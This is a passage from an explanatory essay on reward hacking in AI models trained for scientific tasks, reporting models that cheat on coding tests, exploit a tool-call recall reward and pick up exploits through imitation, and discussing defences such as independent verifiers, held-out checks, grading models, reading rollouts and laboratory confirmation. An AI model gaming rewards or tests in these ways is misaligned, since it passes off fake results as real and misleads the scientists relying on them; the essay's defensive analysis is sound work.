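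MacDiarmid and colleagues found that if the instructions during training said that exploiting the tests was acceptable, the model still cheated on the coding tasks but largely stopped misbehaving elsewhere. Apparently, much of the wider misbehavior came from learning to cheat when cheating seemed forbidden. Because the model still cheats on the original task, this remedy doesn't help a scientist who needs that task done properly.

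According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, sophisticated reward hacking also persists in deployed models that hundreds of millions of people can use.

Even a low rate of cheating could matter in a search for rare discoveries. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its runs and produces a convincing fake in another 1%. Then half of the apparent successes are fake. A good check would catch some of the fakes, but a scientist who looks only at the apparent successes will encounter far more cheating than the overall rate suggests.

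### Defences and their limits

Using several measures helps if they fail in different ways. With the earlier verifier, which passes 2% of wrong answers, 66% of rewarded attempts are wrong when 1% of all attempts are correct. Adding a second verifier with the same error rate and independent mistakes reduces that share to 4%. If the second verifier instead passes half of the wrong answers that the first one passes, the share is still 50%. Two neural networks trained on the same measurements are likely to share many mistakes, so a calculation based on different physics, or a different kind of experiment, helps more than another similar network.

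How the measures are combined also matters. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of the program-search system AlphaEvolve, warns about weighted sums. If a score adds predicted binding on a scale of 0 to 10 to drug-likeness on a scale of 0 to 1, a molecule that loses all its drug-likeness still scores higher if it gains two points of binding. Penalties have the same weakness, since a toxic group that adds 3 to the score still raises the total if its penalty is 1. Google Cloud recommends lowering the weight of the dominant measure and raising the penalty substantially, which may take two or three trial runs. For a condition that no molecule may break, it's safer to give violations a reward of zero, as ether0's verifier did.

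Developers can also keep one verifier out of training. If the reward rises while the held-out score stays flat or falls, the model is probably exploiting the reward. EleutherAI paired the exploitable verifiers in its coding problems with a secure one for this purpose, and Renz and colleagues used their other predictor in the same way. But a held-out check gradually loses its value if a team uses it to choose among dozens of trained models, because that choice is also a form of optimisation.

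Hiding the criteria from the model, as Falck and colleagues did when they trained Faraday, gives only partial protection. The model can't read the criteria and write to them directly, but it can still learn what scores well through trial and error.

Falck and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that judging a whole finished attempt leaves less to exploit than a fixed numerical target. A program that compares two curves will accept one that the model drew by hand, whereas a judge that reads and reruns the code can notice that no experiment produced the data. A judge can also reject a trick that nobody anticipated. Such a judge would probably have caught the exploitation of ChemToolBench's recall reward, since any reader can see that something is wrong with 18 calls and no answer.

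On the other hand, a grading model can have faults that are harder to find than a missing precision term. Faraday's judge agreed with itself much more often than with human experts, and training can exploit such consistent preferences. Dariani and colleagues found the fault in their reward by counting calls and fixed it by changing one formula, but a language model's preferences are harder to inspect.

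Human judgement has similar faults. According to Latent Space, White's team tried training models on people's ratings of scientific hypotheses, but it didn't work. The raters paid attention to tone, specific facts and whether an idea was easy to act on, rather than how much the world would change if the hypothesis were true. The team turned instead to whether users clicked on or downloaded the resulting discoveries. This measure covers more of the research process, though an appealing but false finding might also get plenty of clicks.

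I think judging whole attempts is better than using a crude program for open-ended research, but worse than using a precise program where one exists. The two also work well together, because a program can verify quantities such as an atom count or an energy while the judge looks for signs that the model got them improperly.

Reading rollouts is the easiest defence and probably the most neglected. Anyone who looked at a few attempts could easily see the exploits in ChemToolBench and ether0, but the training score did not reveal them. Rollouts get harder to read as training continues. Narayanan and colleagues report that ether0's reasoning became stranger the longer they trained it, with invented words such as "reductamol" and missing parts of molecules, and that some chemists found it too strange to be useful. A team that wants to read the reasoning therefore has to keep it readable during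 training.

Laboratory confirmation is the strongest defence because an experiment doesn't share the errors of a simulation. Experiments can still mislead, since the best mixture in a well plate may not be the best in a tube, and a DNA strand may pass a binding test because it sticks to everything. They are also too slow to score every rollout. A practical compromise is to train on calculations, regularly test a sample of the highest-scoring designs in the laboratory, and stop training or correct the reward when the hit rate falls. The highest-scoring designs are the most likely to exploit errors in the calculations. Testing a few randomly chosen designs as well shows whether a higher score predicts a better result.

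### Errors that imitation copies

A model that imitates expert solutions has no reward to exploit. It won't make 18 tool calls where the experts made three, or add nitrogen gas to a recipe, unless the examples do. When the verifier is weak and good solutions are plentiful, this is a strong reason to prefer imitation.

This protection depends on the examples being correct, because imitation training raises the probability of wrong steps as much as right ones. Some examples become wrong after they are written. In ChemToolBench, several tools query live services, and Dariani and colleagues removed 57 of the 1,623 reference chains for training as corrupt because they no longer gave the recorded results. Outdated chains can harm reinforcement learning too. If a lookup now returns a new value and the model correctly passes it to the next call, the verifier marks that call as wrong.

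Imitation can also spread exploits that reinforcement learning has found. ether0's general model learned from its specialists' rewarded answers, and would have learned their tendency to use nitro groups if the team hadn't filtered out many of the answers containing them. EleutherAI found that after supervised training on one set of exploits, GPT-OSS models also more often used exploits that weren't in the training data. A laboratory that trains a model on another model's successful rollouts therefore needs to check how those rollouts succeeded, even if it never uses a reward itself.
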